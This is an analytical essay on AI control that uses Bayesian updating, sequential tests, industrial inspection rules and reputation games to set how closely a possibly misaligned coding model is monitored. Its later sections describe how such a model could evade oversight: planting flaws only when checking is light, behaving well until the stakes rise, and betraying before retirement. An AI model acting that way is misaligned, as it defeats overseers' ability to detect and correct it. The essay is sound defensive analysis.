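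Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) found it unsafe to assume independence even within one task, and their *E-valuator* treats the scores that a judge gives to an AI agent's successive steps as dependent on one another. Using several detectors does not help much if they all run on the same language model. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives an invented example of a caregiving robot with three safety checks, which fail 5%, 10% and 8% of the time. If the checks failed independently, any given pair would fail together in less than 1% of cases, but the example assumes 2% because they share a model. For the shop, a second opinion from a person, or from a model with a different origin, is more useful than another alarm from the same model.

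The value of even the first alarm depends on a false-alarm rate that the developer may barely know. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) discusses a newborn screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives before its first positive. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. The baby who tested positive certainly has the disorder if the test never gives false positives, but the chance is only 4.9% if the false-positive rate is one in 13,000. A record of 13,000 tests can hardly distinguish between those two rates.

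### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a misaligned model would be caught on 0.05% of tasks and an aligned model never would. Each clean task then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9995, and 1,000 of them together have a ratio of 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.61. This lowers a 10% credence that the model is misaligned only to about 6.3%, because even a misaligned model would have a 61% chance of getting through 1,000 tasks without being caught. It takes about 3,200 clean tasks to offset one alarm.

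Assuming that an aligned model never causes an alarm is a simplification, because any alarm would then prove misalignment. For an alarm to be five times as likely under misalignment, an aligned model has to cause one on 0.01% of tasks. Each clean task is then about a fifth weaker as evidence, and 1,000 clean tasks lower the credence to 6.9%. The figure from the simpler assumption is close enough for what follows, but with the correction, reaching a given credence would take about a quarter more clean tasks.

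Kaur shows that clean results quickly become weaker evidence as harm gets rarer. A clean result on 520 test prompts changes the odds by a factor of about 14 in favor of the lower rate if the two candidate harm rates are 1% and 0.5%, but by only 1.3 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%. The strength of the evidence depends on how differently the two kinds of model would behave under the test, so a test that both fail 90% of the time provides no evidence about which kind is being tested. If a dangerous model would fail 90% of the time and a safe one 10%, a single pass shifts the odds toward safe by a factor of nine. With an ordinary set of prompts and the lower pair of harm rates, the same shift would take roughly 4,400 clean answers.

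The shop's developer therefore gains as much from a better detector as from a longer record. If the chance of catching a misaligned model on each task rose from 0.05% to 0.5%, 1,000 clean tasks would lower the developer's credence that the model is misaligned from 10% to 0.07%. It would take 10,000 clean tasks at the old rate. These figures assume that a misaligned model misbehaves at a fixed rate, so they don't apply to one that deliberately behaves well until the developer relaxes oversight.

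### The rule of three

The developer may not know how often a misaligned model would be caught, but the *rule of three* doesn't require that figure. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because an event with rate *p* has probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> of not happening in *n* trials, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or even no complications from keyhole operations. The paper gives the rule for *n* above 30.

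After 1,000 clean tasks, the shop's developer can be 95% confident that the alarm rate is below 0.3%. That bound is six times the 0.05% rate expected of a misaligned model, so the record is far from ruling one out. Lowering the bound to 0.05% takes about 6,000 clean tasks, which by Bayes' rule also reduce the credence that the model is misaligned from 10% to about 0.6%. For very rare events, the amount of clean evidence needed becomes impractical. *Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill fewer people than human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles.

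The bound covers only events that somebody would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises checking how thoroughly a study looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from its finding none. If the shop's detector recognises only one flaw in ten, 1,000 clean tasks give an upper bound of 3% on the rate of flaws, rather than 0.3%.

What counts as a trial also matters. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined results at or near zero that AI developers had published about their models. One of Anthropic's results counts tasks, and the model had thirty attempts at each, but thirty attempts at one task are not thirty independent trials. A 0% published without the number of trials cannot be used in the rule, and it might be a small number rounded down.

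Finally, the rule assumes a constant rate. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a language model that behaves well at release may not continue to, and recommends watching for a *change point*, when the pattern of its outputs changes. A record from before the shop's model got access to the payment system is weak evidence about how the model will use that access.

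Failures may also come in clusters. If the tasks in any one week are so similar that either several contain flaws or none does, then 1,000 tasks over 20 weeks amount to about 20 trials, and the developer can conclude only that fewer than 14% of weeks contain flawed tasks. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied how much doubt about whether tests are independent should weaken claims about safety-critical software. They found that if an assessor begins with too little confidence in the software, a growing record of success can eventually *lower* the confidence that is justified. This can happen because a very long run of successes is also what we would see from software whose failures are clustered, if it had not yet met the conditions that trigger them.

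Putting the 3/*n* bound into Bayes' rule as if it were the best estimate can make a real alarm easier to dismiss, even though assuming a high false-positive rate seems cautious. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show this in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. In the screening programme, the bound gives a false-positive rate of 3/13,000 and a 1.8% chance that the baby has the disorder. Their own estimate, which combined the record with medical experts' opinions, gives a rate of 1/14,000 and a 5.3% chance.

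### From credence to a setting

The developer can now compare two settings for the shop. The loose one replaces 5% of outputs and has a usefulness of 0.885, while the strict one replaces 50% and has a usefulness of 0.75. The comparison assumes that a misaligned model's expected harm per task would equal the value of 1.0 completed tasks under the loose setting and 0.1 under the strict one. This would be true, for instance, if each flaw that got through did as much damage as 1,000 completed tasks are worth, and one got through per 1,000 tasks under the loose setting and per 10,000 under the strict one.

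With a credence of *C*, the loose setting is worth 0.885 − 1.0*C* per task and the strict one is worth 0.75 − 0.1*C*. The strict setting is better when 0.9*C* > 0.135, which means when *C* is above 15%.

| Credence | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3% (after 1,000 clean tasks) | **0.82** | 0.74 |
| 10% (at the start) | **0.785** | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| 36% (after one alarm) | 0.53 | **0.71** |
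| 74% (after two independent alarms) | 0.15 | **0.68** |

The developer should therefore start with the loose setting and switch at the first alarm. It then takes about 2,300 clean tasks to bring the credence back below 15%. If the model is aligned, the false alarm loses the shop about 310 correct completions over those tasks. A second independent alarm would raise the wait to about 5,500 tasks.

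A rough likelihood ratio is enough for this decision. Any alarm at least 1.6 times as likely if the model is misaligned as if it is not raises the credence from 10% to above 15%, so the switch happens whether the true ratio is three or ten. The ratio does affect how long the strict setting should last.

The harm estimates matter more. Halving both would move the crossover to 30%, and doubling both would move it to 7.5%, which would make the strict setting the right choice from the first day. With the original estimates, using only the trusted model is never best, because its usefulness of 0.6 is below the 0.65 that the strict setting offers even if the untrusted model is certainly misaligned. If the harms were ten times as large, the strict setting would be best between 1.5% and 15%, and the trusted model alone would be best above 15%.

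### Wald's two boundaries

The crossover determines which setting to use today. Before making decisions that are hard to reverse, such as withdrawing the model or dismissing the staff who review its code, it is sensible for a developer to wait until the evidence is strong. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how long to wait. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, published the same year, he described the method as a rule for collecting cases until they justify choosing one of two actions, with risks of error that the investigator sets in advance.

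The test keeps a running product of likelihood ratios, which starts at 1. Let α be the acceptable chance of judging an aligned model misaligned, and β the acceptable chance of judging a misaligned model aligned. The developer concludes that the model is misaligned if the product reaches (1 − β)/α, concludes that it is aligned if the product falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise keeps monitoring. With α = 5% and β = 1%, the boundaries are 19.8 and about 0.0105. Two independent alarms in quick succession raise the product to 25, which is above the upper boundary. Without any alarms, the product reaches the lower boundary after about 9,100 tasks.

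Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that when choosing between two exact hypotheses, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. The stated error rates don't hold if the developer has misjudged how often a misaligned model would be caught.

Wald's test is a poor guide to the day-to-day setting. For a developer who started at 10%, the boundaries correspond to credences of about 69% and 0.1%. Someone who kept the loose setting until the product crossed the upper boundary would still be using it after the first alarm, at a credence of 36%, and would lose an expected 0.19 tasks on every task. While the test is undecided, the shop still has to run under some setting, and the crossover determines which. (Many organisations avoid such calculations altogether and use fixed switching rules.)

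Sadhuka and colleagues built a one-sided version of the test for AI agents. It raises an alarm when the running ratio exceeds a limit. If the ratio is exact, a limit of 1/α keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below α, even if someone checks the ratio after every step. But they had to estimate the ratio from a few hundred earlier runs, and with a limit close to 1/α, the false-alarm rate exceeded its target on two of the three datasets in their main comparison. Setting the limit from past runs fixed this. On a set of mathematics problems, with α at 30%, their method halted failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives.

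These were honest failures, with plenty of examples of both success and failure to learn from. The shop has no past deployments of a model known to be misaligned, so it would have to estimate likelihood ratios from planted flaws and judgement. Refining the test also may not be the best use of the developer's effort. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared the method with a simple threshold on the latest score, and found that the threshold was competitive overall and caught problems earlier. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice between the two. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs with a detector trained for the task, but fewer than 80% with a general-purpose one.

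### What a setting reveals

The choice of setting also affects how much the developer will learn. The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. At a 10% credence that the model is misaligned, the developer's best choice is the loose setting, worth 0.785 per task. If the developer could find out for certain, they would use the loose setting nine times in ten and the strict one otherwise, for an average of 0.8615. Certainty is therefore worth about 0.077 per task, or 77 completed tasks over the next 1,000.

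An imperfect test is worth less. Suppose a misaligned model would fail it half the time and an aligned one 5% of the time. A failure raises the credence that the model is misaligned to 53% and leads to the strict setting, while a pass lowers it to 5.5% and leaves the setting unchanged. The test is worth about 32 completed tasks over the next 1,000, all of it from the failures, because a result that doesn't change the setting has no value for this decision.

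A stricter setting may yield less of this information. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a safety monitor that makes a car brake. If nothing then happens, the outcome doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Similarly, if the shop defers by replacing a suspicious refund button and deleting the original, it will never find out what the original would have done.

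Suppose that under the strict setting most of the flaws are in code that the shop discards unread, so that the chance of catching a misaligned model on any one task falls from 0.05% to 0.01%. After one alarm, it would take about 11,500 clean tasks instead of 2,300 to bring the credence back below 15%. If the model was aligned, the shop would lose about 1,550 completed tasks to the false alarm instead of 310. The shop could be stuck in the strict setting largely because clean tasks under that setting are weaker evidence that the model is aligned.

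The developer can address this by keeping the discarded outputs and studying some of them. With cars, researchers have to simulate what would have happened without the intervention, including how other drivers would have reacted, and Salako and Muhammad caution that the answer depends on the simulation. Code is easier to study because the developer can run the rejected button on a copy of the shop. If the strict setting includes this kind of review, it may reveal more than the loose one, because reviewers examine half of all outputs closely instead of a twentieth.

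Developers of self-driving cars face a harsher form of the problem. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes it as circular, because only large-scale deployment can show how safe a car is, but deployment is hard to justify until that is known. Salako and Muhammad point to staged deployment as one response, in which developers keep risk low at first and increase exposure as the clean record grows. A trusted model makes this easier for the shop, which can use the untrusted model under the strict setting and still complete 75% of its tasks.

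### Copies and successors

A company may run hundreds of copies of a model with the same weights. If one is misaligned, the others probably are too, so the developer should keep a single credence for all of them. An alarm from the copy that maintains one shop is a reason to tighten the setting in every shop. Clean tasks can also be pooled across copies, but copies doing similar work under similar instructions tend to succeed or fail together, so their pooled record is weaker evidence than the same number of independent tasks. Copies with different tools or stored memories may also behave differently, and an alarm that depends on one shop's files is weaker evidence about the rest.

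A successor has new weights, so its predecessor's record is weaker evidence about whether it is misaligned. Suppose the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the successor is aligned or misaligned just as its predecessor was, and a 20% chance that the new training determines its alignment independently, with a 10% risk of misalignment. If the predecessor's probability of misalignment was 36% after one alarm, the successor's starts at 0.8 × 36% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 31%, and the successor belongs in the strict setting. If 6,000 clean tasks had lowered the predecessor's probability to 0.6%, the successor's starts at about 2.4%. It can't start below 2%, however long the predecessor's clean record, because the second term alone contributes 2%.

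Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, found a similar limit for a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions in the same city. They assumed an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and calculated the lowest confidence in the car's summer safety that the evidence would justify. This lower bound was 84.4% with 200 clean summer trials alone and 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter trials as well. Further winter trials would have added little. The 1,000 winter trials were worth about 120 summer trials. The car had not changed, so the number would probably be lower for a model with new weights.

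Some engineers would give such a record no weight. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers it probably infeasible to reuse data from earlier versions of machine-learning software, because nobody can explain how the models work and hence what an update has changed. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) is less absolute, but notes that doubt about the effect of a change often outweighs everything known about the old system. It also warns that treating the old record as the new system's own makes the estimate slow to correct, and that a longer record makes it slower.

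We can use the likelihood ratio to decide between these views case by case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) suggests asking how probable the old evidence would be if the claim about the new version were true, and how probable if it were false. After a minor update, the predecessor is much more likely to have been misaligned if the successor is, so the predecessor's clean record is some evidence that the successor is aligned. After a complete retraining, the record may be almost equally probable either way, which would put the ratio close to 1.

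Alarms should be treated differently from clean records when the successor is an attempted repair. Suppose the developer finds a planted flaw, retrains the model and wants to reset the credence to 10%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that, for ordinary software, it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume the repair changed nothing than to restart the count. For the shop, the retrained model therefore starts at a credence of 36%, under the strict setting, and has to complete the 2,300 clean tasks itself.

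## Rules that tighten and relax checking

Since the 1940s, factories have varied how strictly they check goods without calculating a credence. Inspectors follow a written rule under which they check more after a certain number of bad results and less after a certain number of good ones. In AI control terms, the rule is a macro-protocol and the levels of checking are micro-protocols.

The best-known rules come from MIL-STD-105, a standard that grew out of the US military's need to accept munitions without inspecting every one. According to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the standard became popular worldwide for government and private contracts. The US Army stopped supporting it in 1995, but civilian versions are still in use.

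### Normal, tightened and reduced inspection

The last military version, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), is meant for goods that arrive in a continuing series of batches. It uses an *acceptable quality level*, the highest average share of defective items that still counts as satisfactory. The inspector takes a random sample from each batch and rejects the batch if the sample contains too many defects.

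Suppose each batch has 2,000 items and the acceptable level is 1.5%. Under normal inspection, the inspector checks 125 items and accepts the batch if at most five are defective. Under tightened inspection, the inspector still checks 125 items but accepts the batch only if at most three are defective. Under reduced inspection, the inspector checks only 50 items and accepts the batch if at most four are defective, but if three or four are defective, the next batch goes back to normal inspection.

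Inspection starts at the normal level and changes as follows:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | The inspector rejects two batches out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | The inspector accepts five batches in a row |
| Normal to reduced | The inspector accepts ten batches in a row, their samples contain few enough defects in total, production is steady, and reduced inspection seems desirable |
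| Reduced to normal | The inspector rejects a batch or finds a borderline number of defects, production becomes irregular, or other conditions warrant it |
| Tightened to stopped | The inspector rejects five batches in total during one spell of tightened inspection |

Only a batch's first inspection counts, so a supplier can't improve its record by repairing rejected batches and sending them back. The limit on total defects for moving to reduced inspection is also quite strict. In the example, ten samples contain 1,250 items. Brown and Rutemiller's *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics of the MIL-STD-105D Sampling* reproduces a table from the 1963 version that allows 13 defects among them. A supplier exactly at the acceptable level would average about 19.

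The rules separate good suppliers from bad ones fairly quickly. If 1.5% of items are defective, normal inspection accepts about 99% of batches, and it takes about 1,900 batches on average to trigger tightened inspection. If 5% are defective, normal inspection accepts 40% of batches and tightened inspection accepts 12%. The inspector then moves to tightened inspection after about 3.4 batches on average and stops after about 5.7 more, having accepted roughly two of those nine batches.

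After a stop, inspection resumes only when the supplier has taken corrective action, and it starts at the tightened level. The Department of Defense's 1963 version had a harsher rule, which stopped inspection once ten batches in a row had stayed on tightened inspection. A supplier that passed four batches, failed one, passed four more and failed another could be stopped despite passing eight out of ten. Brown and Rutemiller report that critics, especially Japanese manufacturers, found the switching rules too severe for goods near the acceptable level. Japan's version already stopped inspection after five rejections instead, as the 1989 standard later did.

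The military's later standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, requires both a run of good batches and a fix for the cause of the defects before inspection returns from tightened to normal. For the shop, this would mean finding out why the untrusted model wrote a flawed refund button, even if its next outputs were clean.

The current international version, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), adds a level below reduced inspection, where inspectors skip some batches from qualified producers at random. According to ISO, switching between levels automatically protects the buyer when quality falls and gives the producer a reason to keep quality high. This incentive, like deterrence in an inspection game, works only if the producer cares about the penalty.

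### What switching gains

Switching can also make a small sample more useful. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a simple scheme in which the inspector always checks 20 items from a batch, allowing one defect under normal inspection and none under tightened inspection. The inspector tightens after any rejection and returns to normal after any acceptance. If P<sub>N</sub> and P<sub>T</sub> are the chances of accepting a batch under normal and tightened inspection, the long-run share of batches accepted is P<sub>T</sub>/(1 − P<sub>N</sub> + P<sub>T</sub>).

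| Share of items defective | Always normal | Always tightened | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 67% | 92% |
| 8% | 52% | 19% | 28% |

The switching scheme accepts almost as many of the good supplier's batches as normal inspection does, and rejects nearly as many of the bad supplier's batches as tightened inspection does, because a bad supplier is under tightened inspection most of the time. The shop would benefit in the same way from being strict only with a model that kept producing flaws.

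### Dodge's continuous plan

Code doesn't always arrive in batches. In 1943 Harold Dodge of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a plan for inspecting items one at a time as they come off a production line. The inspector checks every item until *i* in a row are good, then checks only a random fraction *f*. At the first defect, the inspector goes back to checking every item. The inspector replaces each defective item they find with a good one, much as deferral replaces a harmful output.

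Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out the mathematics. Let *p* be the share of items that are defective when made, and let *q* = 1 − *p*. A spell of full inspection lasts (1 − *q*<sup>*i*</sup>)/(*pq*<sup>*i*</sup>) items on average, and a spell of sampling lasts 1/(*fp*). Combining the two gives the average fraction inspected:

*F* = *f*/(*f* + (1 − *f*)*q*<sup>*i*</sup>).

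The inspector replaces the defects in that fraction, so the outgoing defect rate is *p*(1 − *F*). With *i* = 50 and *f* = 0.1, the plan gives these averages:

| Defect rate when made | Length of full inspection | Length of sampling | Share inspected | Outgoing defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 items | 1,000 items | 16% | 0.84% |
| 2% | 87 items | 500 items | 23% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 167 items | 250 items | 46% | 2.2% |
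| 6% | 351 items | 167 items | 71% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 1,930 items | 100 items | 96% | 0.44% |

The outgoing defect rate peaks at about 2.2%, when *p* is about 4%. It is lower for a better process, which makes fewer defects, and for a worse one, which rarely produces fifty good items in a row, so the inspector keeps checking everything and replaces nearly all the defects. The peak is called the *average outgoing quality limit*, and it lets the factory promise an average of no more than 2.2% defective items without knowing how good its process is.

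This guarantee depends on the inspector recognising every defect in the items they check. If they recognise only half, and 20% of items are defective, about 10% of the output will be defective even though the inspector checks almost everything. As the process gets worse, the defect rate in the output keeps rising instead of reaching a peak. A trusted model that misses half of all flaws therefore can't provide this guarantee.

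False alarms cause the opposite problem. The detector in the earlier example flagged 5% of harmless outputs, so if every flag counted as a defect, the shop would have to check about 59% of a perfectly aligned model's outputs. Hryniewicz considers the immediate return to full inspection the weakest point of Dodge's plan, because it makes the workload change so often. A later version by Dodge and Torrey keeps sampling after one defect and returns to full inspection only if another turns up soon, usually within the next *i* items checked. With *i* = 50, this would cut the share checked from 59% to 43% but raise the outgoing limit from 2.2% to 2.9%.

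Belyaev's 1975 version is stricter because it adds the unfinished part of a run to the next one. If an inspector who needs 50 good items finds a defect at the fortieth, the next run must be 60 items long, the remaining ten plus 50 more. Under this rule, any process with a steady defect rate of 2% or higher ends up under full inspection permanently, and the limit on the outgoing defect rate falls to about 1.0%.

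### A producer that watches the inspector

Dodge's limit assumes that the process is in *statistical control*. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959) defines this as each item having the same probability of being defective, independently of the others. A worn drill bit roughly meets this condition, because the rate at which it produces defects doesn't depend on whether anyone is inspecting. The assumption fails for a producer that knows which phase the inspector is in and makes defects only when checking is light.

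*A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (Lieberman, 1953) proved that Dodge's plan still guarantees a limit without statistical control, but a higher one. Suppose the producer makes perfect items during full inspection and only defective ones during sampling. Full inspection ends after 50 items, and sampling then lasts ten items on average before the inspector catches a defect. On average, nine defects get through in every 60 items, or 15%, which is nearly seven times Dodge's limit. The general formula is (1 − *f*)/(1 + *if*). If the same producer spread its defects evenly, the inspector would check almost everything, and only about 0.02% of the output would be defective.

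Belyaev's longer runs do not help against this producer, because it makes no defects during full inspection. The simple batch scheme has a similar weakness. If a supplier sent one perfect batch whenever inspection was tightened, and batches with 8% defects otherwise, the scheme would accept 52% of its bad batches instead of 28%.

White (1965) worked out worst cases of this kind for a large class of continuous sampling plans by treating "Nature" as a decision-maker that chooses when to submit defects. Hryniewicz notes that critics often call the resulting limits unrealistic because they assume an all-knowing demon trying to outsmart the inspector. That objection is fair for a factory, but developers worry that an untrusted model will react to inspection, so 15% is the safer figure to plan around.

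In 1945, Wald and Wolfowitz published plans that limit the expected share of flawed outputs that get through, even if the producer arranges the flaws to evade checks. *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production* (Girshick, 1948) explains one of them. Suppose a shop divides every 1,250 outputs into 125 groups of ten and checks one random output from each group. Once it has found three flaws, it checks everything in the remaining groups. Random checks of one output in ten miss nine flaws on average for each one they find, however the producer arranges them. These checks find at most three flaws, so the expected number that get through is at most 27 in 1,250, or about 2.2%. For *N* groups of *k* outputs, with full checking after *m* flaws, the limit is ((*k* − 1)/*k*)(*m*/*N*).

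This is the same limit as in Dodge's example, and it no longer depends on how the producer behaves. But the plan is weaker against a process that produces flaws at a steady rate. If 10% of outputs are flawed, it checks 78% of all outputs and leaves 2.2% flawed, whereas Dodge's plan checks 96% and leaves 0.44% flawed. As in the inspection games, the producer also must not see when the inspector has used a group's one check.

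Girshick adds that the demon can still arrange the defects so that quality varies greatly between stretches of output. A limit on the average is also of little use if a single flaw could be disastrous.

### Rules that an outsider can check

Someone auditing a fixed rule needs only a list of results. If the rule requires five accepted batches in a row before inspection relaxes, two auditors counting them will get the same answer. A credence is harder to audit because it depends on where the developer started. The alarm raised the shop's developer from 10% to 36%, past the 15% crossover. The same alarm would raise a developer who started at 3% to only 13%, and that developer could keep the loose setting. An outsider would have trouble showing that 3% was the wrong starting point, and a developer losing money to deferral would have a reason to prefer it.

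Simple rules are also easier for staff to follow. Dodge's advice, in a profile published by the American Society for Quality (ASQ), was "If you want a method or system used, keep it simple!" A simpler rule need not be less effective. Brown and Rutemiller removed the limits on total defects from the 1963 standard and compared the results. In one example, with goods exactly at the acceptable level, their version accepted 96.8% of batches instead of 94.7%. With goods three times as bad, the two versions accepted almost the same share, 23.8% and 23.7%.

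But a fixed rule can be badly wrong if its numbers come from a different problem. Fifty good items in a row are useful evidence about a machine whose defect rate may be 4%. In the shop, each task has only a 0.05% chance of exposing a misaligned model, so fifty clean tasks after an alarm lower the credence that the model is misaligned only from 36% to 35%, yet Dodge's rule would still relax checking. A fixed rule also treats a clumsy flaw the same as one that looks deliberate, and doesn't adjust when the model has just gained access to the payment system. Updating a credence can account for both.

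A developer can combine the two methods by using Bayes' rule to choose the numbers in advance and then keeping them fixed. In the earlier example, it took about 2,300 clean tasks after one alarm before the loose setting was worthwhile again. Setting *i* to 2,300 in Dodge's plan would also lower the outgoing limit to about 0.05%, provided that the process was in statistical control and the checks recognised every flaw. However, restarting the count would have to require more than an ordinary flag, because if even 1% of harmless outputs restarted it, the developer would practically never reach 2,300 clean tasks in a row.

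Under the military standard, inspectors can use their judgement to refuse reduced inspection to a supplier that qualifies for it, or to end it when "other conditions" make that sensible, but they can't grant it to a supplier that doesn't qualify. The shop's developer could likewise let staff tighten the setting whenever something worries them, but relax it only when the count allows.

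## What a clean record shows about a patient opponent

Rules that relax checking after a run of good results work best if a misaligned model misbehaves at a steady rate. But a model that gains from staying in use might behave perfectly until it can gain more by misbehaving. Economists call it *pooling* when two types of player act identically, so that observers can't tell them apart. If a misaligned model acts exactly as an aligned one would, a clean task is equally likely from either. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the developer's credence stays at 10% however many clean tasks the record contains.

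### A game that lasts two months

Suppose the shop's developer has the untrusted model write page layouts in the first month and payment code in the second. To a misaligned model, planting a flaw is worth 1 in layout code and 5 in payment code. The developer discovers any flaw at the end of the month, after it has done its damage, and withdraws the model. There is also a 20% chance that they replace the model after the first month for an unrelated reason.

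A misaligned model gains 1 if it plants a flaw at once and an average of 0.8 × 5 = 4 if it waits, so it waits. The first month is therefore certain to be clean whether or not the model is misaligned, and the developer's credence that it is misaligned stays at 10%. If the developer had assumed that a misaligned model would plant a flaw in the first month half the time, the clean month would have lowered that credence to 5.3%, and they would have moved the model to payment code while underestimating the risk by almost half.

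This happens because the stakes rise so much. If a flaw in the second month were worth less than 1.25, waiting would gain the model less than 1 on average, so it would plant its flaw in the layout code. A clean first month would then prove that the model was aligned. The developer learns from good behaviour only if a misaligned model would have a reason to behave differently.

### Imitating a better type

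Economists first analyzed such imitation in firms that want to look tough. In the standard example, a chain store operates in many towns, and a local rival in each town decides in turn whether to open. If the rival stays out, it gets nothing and the chain keeps its monopoly profit. If the rival opens, the chain can either share the market or start a price war. Sharing gives the rival 0.5 and the chain 0, while in a price war the rival loses 0.5 and the chain loses 1.

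The chain never fights, although fighting early rivals to scare off later ones seems like the obvious strategy. In the last town there is nobody left to scare, so the chain will share the market with the rival that opens there. The rival in the second-last town can work this out, and knows that a price war there would not deter the last rival, so it opens too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

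*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that the argument fails if the rivals have a small doubt about the chain. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that it enjoys price wars. With 100 towns, an ordinary chain would then fight any of the first 96 rivals that opened, because giving in once would reveal that it was ordinary and encourage every later rival to open. The rivals know this, so the first 97 stay out. Their estimate remains exactly 10% until the third-last rival opens. An ordinary chain fights that rival with probability 1/3, and if the chain fights, the estimate rises to 25%.

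A misaligned model imitating an aligned one has an easier task than the ordinary chain, because the shop's developer already thinks the model is 90% likely to be aligned. If the rivals had started at 90% instead of 10%, the ordinary chain would have been willing to fight in every town except the last.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, found the same pattern in a model where rivals suspect that the chain may be following a fixed rule. They also showed that a reputation is worth more to a firm, and the firm will pay more to keep it, when the firm has more future chances to use it and cares more about the future. The chain stops imitating a rule-following firm as the end of the game approaches. So if an untrusted model could know that its developer plans to retire it next month, the developer should be wary of relaxing checks in the model's final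 weeks.

### Advisers who earn trust and spend it

The chain store benefits from being feared, whereas an untrusted model would benefit from being relied on. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies how someone decides whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser can earn trust only by giving accurate information or useful service. An adviser with opposed interests may do so for a while and then "cash in" on the reputation. In a version with loans, the lender gradually lends more while the borrower, who may be a friend or an enemy, keeps repaying.

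In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) distinguishes two effects of judging an adviser by past advice. The *discipline effect* is that a bad adviser gives less biased advice to keep its influence, and the *sorting effect* is that the listener may learn which kind of adviser it has. These effects can work against each other. In the two-month game, discipline is complete in the first month, so there is no sorting.

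Good advisers change their behaviour too. In Morris's model, a good adviser may withhold honest advice because a biased adviser would have said the same thing. If the adviser cares enough about future influence, its advice conveys no information. An aligned coding model might likewise avoid an unfamiliar encryption library, even if it is the best choice for the refund button, because unfamiliar libraries set off alarms. The shop would then get worse code even though the developer had replaced nothing, and it could not tell why from its usefulness figures. This would happen only if the model knew what triggers alarms and cared about how it looked, so it is a possible drawback of strictness that has not been established.

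### Raising the stakes slowly

If large jumps in stakes give a misaligned model a reason to wait, smaller jumps should give it less reason. In the two-month game, the developer could raise the stakes by just under 25% a month and a misaligned model would still do better by acting now. Raising the stakes from 1 to 5 at that rate would take eight months.

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) analyses partners who are unsure of each other, jointly set the stakes of their relationship, and separately choose whether to cooperate or betray. The stakes start small. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) studies a version closer to the shop's. In each period, a principal chooses a level of trust α between 0 and 1. If the agent cooperates, both gain α. If the agent betrays, it gains α*x*, the principal loses an amount proportional to α, and the relationship ends. Only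 the agent knows *x*, which measures how tempting betrayal is.

An agent is indifferent between betraying now and betraying in the next period when

α<sub>now</sub>*x* = α<sub>now</sub> + δα<sub>next</sub>*x*,

where δ is the value of a gain in the next period relative to the same gain now. If the principal raises trust by a larger factor than (*x* − 1)/(δ*x*), the agent prefers to wait. In their numerical examples δ is about 0.905, so cooperating for ever at full trust is worth about 10.5, and an agent with *x* below 10.5 never needs to betray. For an agent with *x* = 30, the limit on growth is 6.8% per period, which doubles the stakes in about 11 periods. For one with *x* = 11.5 it is 0.9%, and doubling takes about 76.

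The limit is lower than in the two-month game because these agents also gain from the relationship while they wait. The hardest misaligned model to expose would therefore be one that does nearly as well by continuing to work as by betraying. To expose such a model, a developer would have to raise the stakes so slowly that the model might be retired before the process was finished.

In one of Hua and Watson's examples, where the stakes rise faster, about 62% of agents are the kind that will eventually betray the principal, and all of them wait until period 30, when trust reaches its maximum. Both kinds of agent behave well for the first 29 periods, so a clean record over that time doesn't change the principal's estimate of which kind it faces.

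In another example, all of these agents betray in the first period, because the principal's schedule is so slow that they gain nothing by waiting. But this outcome depends on the principal keeping to the schedule. After one clean period, the principal can conclude that the agent will never betray, and so has no reason to keep trust low. An agent who expected the principal to move straight to full trust would behave well for one period and betray in the next. Hua and Watson therefore look for outcomes that hold despite the principal's temptation to change the plan. In these outcomes, trust still starts low and rises gradually, and lasting cooperation with good agents is possible no matter how many bad ones there are.

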